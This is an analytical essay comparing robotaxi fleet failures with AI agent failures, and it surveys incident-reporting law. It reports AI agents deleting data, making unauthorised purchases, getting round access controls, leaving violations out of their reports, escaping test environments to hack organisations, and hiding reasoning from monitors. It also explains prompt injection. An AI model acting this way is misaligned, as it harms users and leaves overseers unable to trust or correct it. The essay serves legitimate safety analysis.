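On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Most of the cars got through, crossing more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the ones that waited added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

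Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends two a minute in total. That is a fifth of what the workers can handle, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait half an hour.

When Waymo removed the driver, it moved the takeover to a small group of remote staff who each help many cars, and the power cut produced hundreds of takeovers at the same time. The June recall for construction zones makes Waymo depend on these staff more, because part of the remedy gives them more ability to help a car that has entered one.

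### Faults that strike many cars at once

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently of one another, but cars with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day. Twelve of the 13 construction zone entries that Waymo listed for April and May happened on just two days.

The software may not be the only reason for this, since a badly marked closure can also confuse several human drivers in a row. Nobody has published how many people drove into the same lanes. But people usually soon notice that they are among cones and machinery, and they can decide not to follow a car they see going the wrong way.

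Faults shared across a fleet affect its worst days more than its average day. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a one-in-1,000 chance of making a certain error on any day. If the errors are independent, the fleet makes one a day on average, and a day with ten or more happens about once in nine million days. If the errors instead all come from one condition that occurs once in 1,000 days and makes every car fail, the average is still one a day, but all 1,000 errors happen on the same day. The expected loss is the same in both cases if each error does the same harm.

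Harm may also grow faster than the number of cars. Traffic can drive around one stalled robotaxi, but 20 on the streets around a fire station could delay every engine based there. Waymo has come closest to a failure like this during the power cut, the kind of emergency in which a city most needs clear streets.

### Little injury so far

The harm these failures caused was usually far smaller than the harm they could have caused.

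| Case | Harm that occurred | Harm that was plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | One death | One death |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | One serious injury, partly due to another driver | One death |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | No collisions in the recall filing | Death of a child |
| Waymo, power cut, 2025 | Blocked intersections | Deaths from delayed ambulances or fire engines |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | No injury, as the car was empty | Drowning of the passengers |
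| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | No collisions or injuries | Deaths of several road workers or passengers |
| Waymo, police directing traffic, 2026 | One collision | Serious injury at an intersection |

These cases are good evidence that automation adds new kinds of failure, but much weaker evidence that it makes accidents worse. The Uber and Cruise cases involved grave harm, but they are famous for that reason, and neither company still runs robotaxis. Waymo has had more failures, most of which injured nobody.

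The absence of injuries in the freeway closures is only mildly reassuring. By the rule of three, 11 entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as about one in four per entry. That limit is too low, because three of the 11 entries happened on the same day and were hardly independent. A car driving at speed among road workers could kill several people in one crash, so a modest number of further entries might have led to a disaster.

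The claim of net harm does not hold for Waymo on ordinary streets, because its crash record there already includes any collisions these failures caused. Whether the claim holds on freeways is not yet known.

### One update for every car

When every car shares a fault, the company can also correct it in all of them at once. A police officer or instructor has to correct human drivers' bad habits one driver at a time. Waymo replaced the faulty school bus software in 3,067 cars in 12 days. Updates are easier for Waymo than for Tesla because Waymo owns all of its cars and doesn't need customers to install anything.

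A robotaxi recall often records a repair that the company has already made. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, covers 1,212 Waymo cars that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers when running software older than a November 2024 release. Waymo filed the recall six months after that release.

| Recall filed | Defect | Cars | First event listed | Remedy in all cars | State in early December 2026 |
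|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | NHTSA is checking whether it worked |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Restrictions the same day | Apparently no final remedy |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Similar incidents since October |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | None; cars kept off freeways | Waymo is working on a fix |
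| November 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 | One collision | 6 November 2026 | Update complete |

Waymo took longer to find and understand the faults than to distribute the fixes. It took 56 days from the first known school bus event to update the last car, and it decided to send out the fix on day 38. The construction zone fix took 79 days, including 13 for the software rollout.

Restricting where the cars go is faster than repairing them. After the flooded road incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules on the same day to keep the whole fleet away from roads at risk. No authority could get every human driver in a city to do the same that quickly. But a restriction works only if the company can tell in advance where the danger is. Waymo had restricted freeway driving after the April incidents, but it lifted the restriction once it had improved how its cars dealt with closures,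 and the seven cars drove through the cones in May.

Software updates can introduce faults as well as fix them. The school bus problem arrived with an update, and Waymo says the behaviour had not appeared in any earlier release. This is an example of the weakness in pooling miles across software versions.

A repair can also fix one cause of a failure and leave others. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review of the school bus remedy in November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The update may still have reduced violations. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and almost a year passed between the fix and the review, so most violations could have come after the update even if it had halved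 their rate.

The public can't calculate the rate because NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents, as the small blog Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The blog also reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. If that is true, later changes may have worked better than the recall. But citations depend on someone seeing the car, and schools close for the summer.

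The freeway repair appears to have worked less well. Waymo listed 13 entries into construction zones over 38 days in the spring, before the update, and 11 incidents in closed lanes over 40 days in the autumn, after it. The incidents continued, but their rate per mile may have fallen, because the fleet grew by about a sixth between the two recalls and Waymo may have driven far more freeway miles in the autumn. It has not published those miles.

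In early December, the closed-lane fault was the clearest example of a problem Waymo had not yet fixed. California will keep its restriction until Waymo corrects it, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo had promised a final remedy for flooded roads, but NHTSA noted in May that the company had not yet supplied one, and Waymo does not seem to have announced one since. After the power cut, Waymo said it would update its cars to handle dark signals more decisively during an outage. Simulations can test that change, but testing the cars and their remote staff together under real conditions requires another large power cut.

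## What is known so far about failures of AI agents

AI agents mostly act on software, so their failures tend to destroy data, spend money or expose private information rather than injure people. Researchers and companies have studied these failures in tests, in records of how people use agents, in a large experiment and in reports of individual incidents. Only the tests and the experiment give failure rates, and because the testers chose the tasks, often to provoke failures, those rates are closer to simulator results than to airline statistics.

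### Whether newer models fail less

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted each task five times. Some tasks involved web research and handling files, and others simulated an airline's customer service. They measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the others scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 60 per cent of the time scores 0.04. Both have the same accuracy, but a user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent.

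Reliability improved only a little over those two years, while accuracy improved much more. Consistency stayed low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Harmful behaviour improved more. In the customer service test, the newest models broke rules, such as checking a caller's identity, much less often than older ones, and most of their remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. This resembles the airline record, in which accidents became rarer without clearly becoming deadlier. But the test had only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the severity.

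Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured damage more directly, by comparing a simulated company's database before and after each run. The smallest of nine models did damage on seven of 20 tasks. The four most capable each did damage on only one, the same task for all four, which required the agent to wait for a review board to approve a change to a computer system. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in five of its 32 attempts at this task (16 per cent) and handled the other 27 correctly. A single test run would therefore miss the problem 84 per cent of the time, and a tester would need about 18 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 33 per cent, so the number of runs needed could be between 8 and 55.

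Khurdi's counts are also weak evidence of a difference in severity. In 18 of 20 damaging runs by three other models on this task, the agent edited only text, such as the change's description or closing notes, and left its status alone. In at least four of Opus's five damaging runs, the agent altered the status, which is closer to the harm the approval step is meant to prevent. Five runs are too few to show that capable models fail worse, and an older Llama model made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while claiming it had refused. Khurdi also designed the tasks to provoke damage, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work.

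An AI agent's results in clean conditions are a poor guide to its performance in messy ones. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models on ordinary tasks and on versions with hazards in the environment. The success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9 to 46.3 per cent, while that of the five weakest fell by 24.5 percentage points. The best models had more successes to lose, and they kept about half of them, roughly the average share for all 16 models. But they also became less consistent under hazards, unlike the weakest. These figures count unfinished tasks and don't measure harm.

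Longer tasks may make failures more erratic too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits models' errors into a systematic part, which recurs on every attempt, and a random part. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the random share became. The paper predicts that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and will less often pursue a wrong goal consistently. Random failures are harder to supervise. Tesla could correct a fault that kept recurring at one intersection in Maryland, but a failure that appears once in six attempts at the same task gives users and developers less evidence for diagnosing it.

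### What the developers' own figures show

Developers report large improvements, with some setbacks. According to hugobowne's *Overview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model's rate of destructive actions was 0.8 per cent, down from 25 per cent two generations earlier. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the next model, Mythos 5, was slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

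OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding work with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model took level-3 actions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported about 53 per cent fewer flags at level 3 or above for GPT-6 Astra than for Sol.

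That is good evidence that serious misbehaviour became less frequent, but it does not show whether the remaining cases are worse on average. If milder flags fell by more than 53 per cent, average severity rose even though serious cases halved. The real improvement may also be smaller than measured, because OpenAI detects misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

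OpenAI also tested both models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, where ambiguous instructions made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The table gives the share of tests that ended in an unwanted outcome.

| | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
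|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The confirmation policy more than halved Sol's unwanted outcomes but made little difference to Astra, which already had few. Astra's remaining failures were mostly unauthorised payments and data leaks. It destroyed nothing in these tests, so the tests provide no evidence that the remaining failures are the worst ones.

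### How agents react to ordinary errors

Some harmful behaviour increases with capability. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated everyday faults, such as a missing file or a web page that would not load. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65 per cent), the agent responded with at least one action that counted as a medium or severe violation, such as getting round access controls or emailing strangers. The researchers found only one such action in 406 successful runs without a fault.

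Five of the 13 types of violation became steadily more common in newer and larger OpenAI models, including searching through unrelated files and getting around website blocks. These take skill, so a weaker agent would more often have had to give up. This is the best evidence so far for the mountain-guide argument that a more capable system gets into worse trouble. But it shows only that some risky actions became more frequent, because the researchers did not measure how much harm each one would have done.

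Every run in the main test contained a fault, so the 65 per cent violation rate applies to tasks with a fault, not to ordinary use as a whole. If one task in 100 contained such a fault, and agents reacted as they did in the test, about 0.65 per cent of tasks would include a violation. Nobody has published how often agents meet these faults in ordinary use.

The agents left about half of the violations out of their final reports. A user who relied on such a report would not know that anything had gone wrong and would not record an incident. Investigators of an airline accident can usually check a crew's account against the flight recorder. Agents often leave logs that could be used the same way, but someone needs a reason to read them.

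### How people supervise agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longer people had used Claude Code, the more often they let it run without any manual approval. Anthropic saw this as a gradual build-up of trust, though some people may have changed the settings to suit their preferences. It also judged that users were still giving agents less freedom than the models could handle.

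By the summer, users were approving 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. People seem to check more carefully when asked to approve a whole task at once than when asked to approve hundreds of its parts separately.

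About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or turned off its prompts for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

Drivers using partial automation show a similar drift, looking away from the road more often. But drivers and Claude Code users fail to intervene for different reasons. The drivers on the Volvo test track had about three seconds to act, whereas Claude Code waits for an answer, so a user who approves a dangerous command has had time to read it.

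### An experiment on approving commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

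This fits Bainbridge's premise that nobody can watch for rare events for long, although the people who clicked through 50 requests may already have been less careful. The testers were not working on their own code and risked nothing, so they may have paid less attention than developers would at work. Anthropic was also promoting its own product, an automatic check that reviews each action and blocks dangerous ones. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

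Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. A person who saw only the few commands that the check flagged as doubtful might do better, but Anthropic did not test that.

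Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained an action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. The share was also lower with the automatic check at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested, so the check did not seem to replace frequent small harms with rare large ones.

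The comparison has the same weakness as Tesla's figures for Autopilot, because users chose when to use the automatic check and may have used it for different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, the share of serious harm there would be smaller even if the agent did just as much damage.

### Documented incidents

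Most public reports of destructive actions come from the person affected or from the developer. Rabanser et al. and Jha et al. cite several. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* contains another, and OpenAI described a case among its own staff. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* covers a fault that affected several users.

| Agent and date of the report | Who reported it | Harm reported |
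|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding assistant, July 2025 | The user, Jason Lemkin | It deleted a live company database despite instructions not to |
| OpenAI's Operator, 2025 | The journalist Geoffrey Fowler | It made a purchase without the user's confirmation |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | A director of AI alignment at Meta | It deleted her emails |
| An early Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Asked to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all users' similar jobs |
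| An unnamed agent, April 2026 | A user posting as JER | It destroyed a company's live data |
| A GPT-5.2 agent, May 2026 | Jha and colleagues | OpenAI blocked their account, and campus security became involved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | OpenAI | It cleaned up three virtual machines the user had not named, possibly losing unsaved work |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Two developers, then OpenAI | It deleted users' files |

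In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked three organisations, a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

These cases support the claim that automation creates new kinds of failure, some more strongly than others. People also delete the wrong files, but it is harder to imagine a human assistant doing what GPT-5.6 Sol did. The user had authorised it to delete three named machines. When it could not find them, it picked three others without asking, killed the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. Most people would have asked which machines the user meant.

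The GPT-5.6 file deletions were a small fleet-wide fault. When users had given the model full access and turned off the sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can access, it tried to change the setting that tells programs where a user's home directory is and mistakenly deleted the whole directory. OpenAI called it "an honest mistake", advised users to choose safer settings and said it was adding safeguards.

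In the OpenClaw case, the Meta director had to take over from the agent under time pressure. She wrote on X that she "had to run" to her computer to stop it, according to Business Insider. She worked on AI alignment, so she probably knew more than most users about what could go wrong.

None of these reports can be used to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 deleted files in "a handful" of cases and that this was extremely rare, but did not say how many sessions there were. Five cases in 10,000 sessions would be alarming, while five in 100 million would be close to the rate of fatal accidents among modern airliners. The table is also biased towards severe cases, because people rarely publicise minor failures such as a lost draft.

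### Brief checks instead of constant watching

Anthropic's automatic check works more like emergency braking than like a driver supervising Autopilot. It intervenes only when it detects danger, and nobody has to stay alert for it to work. In cars, such brief interventions had a clearer benefit than supervised automation. The experiment with testers suggests the same is true for agents, though it is one study by a company with a product to promote. Khurdi also recommends checking each action just before it takes effect, because tests before release miss random failures.

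Such checks have drawbacks. Gusto, one of the companies using Anthropic's check, found that it blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions. Some of those blocks stopped real dangers and others were false alarms. Too many false alarms could lead users to switch the check off, as the captain of the Sukhoi Superjet did with his terrain warning. Jha and colleagues considered stopping any agent that took far more steps than a task normally needs. This prevented violations but left many tasks unfinished.

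Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves. This resembles the arrangement Bainbridge described, in which people get the cases that the machine could not resolve. Those cases may come late in a long session, when the testers performed worst.

Other safeguards can limit the damage after an agent makes a mistake. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measured how often a dangerous action did damage in nine database systems. In one test condition, none of 246 dangerous attempts did damage in Cassandra, compared with 55 of 155 in Valkey. An agent's surroundings therefore affect how severe its mistakes are, just as obstacles near a runway affect how severe an airliner accident is.

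## Where the comparison with aircraft and cars breaks down

The three claims could be tested against accident records in transport only because flying and driving meet certain conditions. For example, flights and miles are easy to count, and the damage from a single crash is limited. AI agents meet some of these conditions partly and others not at all, though they also have advantages that aircraft and cars lack.

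### Counting tasks

Airline flights are similar enough that a rate per million flights means roughly the same thing from one airline to the next. A task for an agent might be renaming a file or moving a company's whole database. Even operators who record their agents' work have to choose a unit for the error rate, such as commands or sessions, and the choice affects the result. Suppose an agent makes one severe error in every million commands. Users whose sessions last 20 commands would have 20 severe errors per million sessions, and users whose sessions last 500 would have 500, although the error rate per command is the same.

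AI agents also lack a human benchmark. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because the police record human crashes, but no public body keeps a similar record of how often office workers delete the wrong data. Without one, nobody can test the net-harm claim for agents in ordinary use, even with a careful count of the agents' failures. Testing the severity claim requires only a fair sample of incidents and the harm each one did, but public reports over-represent severe incidents. One well-documented case is still enough to establish the new-failure claim.

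### No physical limit on the loss

An airliner crash can kill only the people on board and some on the ground. Even when two airliners collided near Delhi, the death toll was 349. This limit makes the average loss easier to estimate, because a long record will contain something close to the worst case. An agent acting on software has no such limit, since with the right passwords it can reach every system its user can reach.

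Suppose that incidents ten times as costly are ten times as rare. Out of 1,111 incidents, 1,000 cost $1,000 each, 100 cost $10,000, ten cost $100,000 and one costs $1 million. Each group adds up to $1 million, for a total of $4 million, which is the expected loss if no incident can cost more than $1 million. If the pattern continues up to $1 billion, the three larger sizes each add another $1 million on average, and the expected loss is $7 million. But a record of 1,111 incidents has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the larger ones. An analyst relying on such a record would underestimate both the expected loss and the average cost of an incident by more than 40 per cent.

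Operators can set their own limits on an agent. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice for companies that train and test advanced agents. It recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, letting it connect only to approved addresses.

Such limits don't always hold. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during testing. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them.

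### Every new version restarts the count

Airliners change slowly, and one model may fly for decades, so it builds up a long safety record. Agents change much faster, so each version has less time to build one. Suppose a developer gives an agent 10,000 test tasks and sees no severe failures. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people give the agent a million tasks a day, there could be as many as 300 severe failures a day.

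| Test tasks without a severe failure | Highest plausible rate | Severe failures a day at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

These figures hold only if the testers notice every severe failure. If the testers relied on the agent's own reports, and those reports left out half of the severe failures, the first limit would double to 600 a day.

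The count of tasks without a severe failure starts again when the developer releases a new version. OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out two months apart. At a million tasks a day, two months without a severe failure would put the rate of such failures below about one in 20 million tasks, but by then the evidence would apply to a model that its developer was already replacing.

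Starting from zero with each new version is too strict, because an update usually keeps most of what worked. But an update can also introduce a new fault, as with Waymo's software. If one update in 20 introduces a severe fault, a model updated monthly has a 46 per cent chance of receiving at least one such fault in a year. Aviation has the same problem less often. The good record of earlier 737s could not show whether the MAX was safe, because MCAS was new.

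The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models, partly allows for this. A developer must publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. But these developers set their own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. An operator can also change how an agent behaves without changing the model, by giving it a new tool or new instructions.

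Conclusions about severity or net harm may therefore be out of date by the time there is enough evidence to support them. Those about new kinds of failure last longer, although a later version of the system may no longer have the fault.

### Shared faults and attackers

Airline accidents are mostly independent of one another, so statisticians can treat them as separate events. But agents at many companies may run on the same model, and one fault can then hit all of them at once, as happened with robotaxis. This makes the severity claim harder to state and test. GPT-5.6 deleted the home directories of a handful of users. If the same fault had hit 1,000 people, an analyst could count 1,000 accidents or one accident 1,000 times as large. The expected loss is the same either way, but the first count raises frequency and the second raises severity.

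Shared faults also make it less effective to use one agent to check another. Suppose a reviewer normally misses one error in ten. If it runs on the same model as the agent it is checking, and that model can't recognise half of the agent's errors, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 55 per cent in total.

The transport records also mostly describe hazards that nobody created to exploit a weakness, such as ice blocking an airspeed probe. AI agents face attackers who look for words that make them misbehave. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. A failure that happens by chance once in a million tasks may be negligible until somebody finds out how to trigger it every time. Ordinary use without attackers can't measure that risk, however long it lasts.

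Boeing leaves deliberate acts out of its accident statistics, and the US agencies make a similar exclusion. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. Actions caused primarily by an attacker's instructions don't count. Hoefer defends the distinction because the two kinds of event can produce similar headlines but are very different, since only an attack involves somebody trying to make the system misbehave. Both kinds of loss matter for the net-harm claim, though. People fall for fraudulent emails too, so a fair test would also count losses from attacks on human workers.

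### Stopping an agent

Agents are often easier to stop safely than aircraft. An operator can stop one within moments, and a paused office task usually harms nobody. Bainbridge's advice to shut a plant down automatically when stopping costs little therefore suits agents well, and the US agencies recommend building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. But some tasks are unsafe to interrupt, such as replacing a database when the agent has deleted the old copy and not finished writing the new one. It is then better to let the agent finish, or to have someone with the right knowledge complete the work.

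Stopping an agent also depends on somebody noticing its mistake. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. People can see a robotaxi drive into a closed lane, but an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for months and do more damage the longer it lasts. The safe state makes severe accidents less likely only if monitoring is fast enough.

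### An aim of its own

Machines in the transport records failed because of a fault or a limit in their design. MCAS, for example, repeatedly pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down, but it had no aim of getting around the crew. An agent with an aim of its own could behave well during testing and badly later. In that case, completing 10,000 test tasks without a failure would put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but give the developer almost no evidence about its failure rate in use.

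The closest case in aviation to an AI agent that deliberately causes harm is the Germanwings co-pilot who flew his airliner into the Alps on purpose. His earlier normal flights were no protection. Such an agent would also be the strongest reason to think automation could make accidents worse, because it could wait until it was able to do the most damage, whereas faults occur at random.

How far this applies to current agents is uncertain. The model that filed the visa applications seems to have been doing its assigned task in the wrong place. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, mentions more worrying behaviour, such as agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but we can't tell from the action alone why an agent took it. If AI mostly fails erratically, as *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts, the comparison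 with industrial accidents remains useful. California's law also covers purposeful misbehaviour by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### What is easier with agents

Developers can let an agent fail in an isolated copy of a company's systems and run thousands of these tests at once. At $1 each, the 3 million tasks in the example would cost $3 million and could finish within days. A robotaxi fleet of Waymo's size would need about 60 years to rule out a rare fault that killed 50 people at a time, if mileage were the only evidence.

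Testers can also replay an agent's failure. With a saved copy of the starting conditions, they can give the agent the same task 100 times, see how often it fails, and then try a fix on the same task. BEA could simulate only the first part of Air France 447's last minutes. Investigators need the right records for a replay, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Replays work less well when the task involved live websites, because the sites change.

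Many of an AI agent's actions can also be undone. A company with a recent backup can restore a deleted database and lose only a few hours of work. Backups don't prevent mistakes, but they make them less severe, which weakens the claim that automation makes accidents worse. They don't help with leaked data or a payment that has already reached a thief.

Mass testing of agents depends on the test environment staying isolated. A simulated car or aircraft can't hit anything real, but agents under test have broken out of their test environments and entered other companies' systems. The US agencies advise using AI systems to attack-test agents' controls only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

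### Reporting rules

Regulators certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers. Airlines must report accidents, and investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer publish the causes. AI has some compulsory incident reporting but very little certification or independent investigation. Volunteers have built databases of AI incidents modelled on aviation's, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that these cover many industries and lack specialist investigators. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage, while other safety-critical fields already use incident data for forecasting.

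California's law requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day also requires reports of serious incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to mandate independent safety audits. The audits start in 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. They are the closest thing in these state laws to aviation's outside checks, though they don't amount to certification.

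Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A separate reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed its main obligations for many of these from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the United States, the White House said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. US agencies' own advice on notifying the government is voluntary.

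California's threshold is much higher than aviation's. If nobody is hurt and the model hasn't deceived its developer, an incident essentially has to cause more than $1 billion in damage to count, while IATA's damage threshold is at most $1 million. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

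OpenAI did notify the EU, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. It recommends compulsory reports of near misses, independent investigation of the most serious cases, and rules on which data developers must keep. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's law as a way to gather evidence before regulating further, but agrees that the state needs better information on serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with compulsory transparency, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

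### Copying aviation's confidential reports

Several proposals are modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, explains why he once used it. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, and he thought he was cleared to enter a restricted area when he had been told to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on another day. NASA protected his identity, and he received limited immunity for reporting promptly.

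The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example for a confidential exchange of AI security incidents and near misses. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, support it, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, with exceptions for security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has gone further and proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

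Accascina finds the analogy sound but the plan incomplete. NASA is neither the regulator nor an airline, but participating organisations would run SAFE and governments could only observe. He wants the reports kept confidential and the lessons published by default. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that the analogy fails at a more basic level. Controllers can see an aircraft stray on radar whether or not the pilot reports it, but the public learned of the recent AI escapes only because the companies chose to disclose them. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that makes pilots willing to report. Accascina conceded the point about visibility but said a common record would be better than none.

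Flores's objection is strong, but it supports compulsory logs and outside access as well as voluntary reports, and aviation has both compulsory and voluntary systems. Immunity is a harder question. Hoefer notes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew, and GovAI wants to pilot legal protection for early reporting. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer doubts that a broad federal database would be very useful and warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. A representative of the Future Society, a think tank, replies that taking part would help a company show that it had acted reasonably.

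*Beyond Training* (2026) takes two principles from aviation, keeping reports separate from liability and making investigators independent. But it agrees with earlier work that no other industry provides a complete template for AI.

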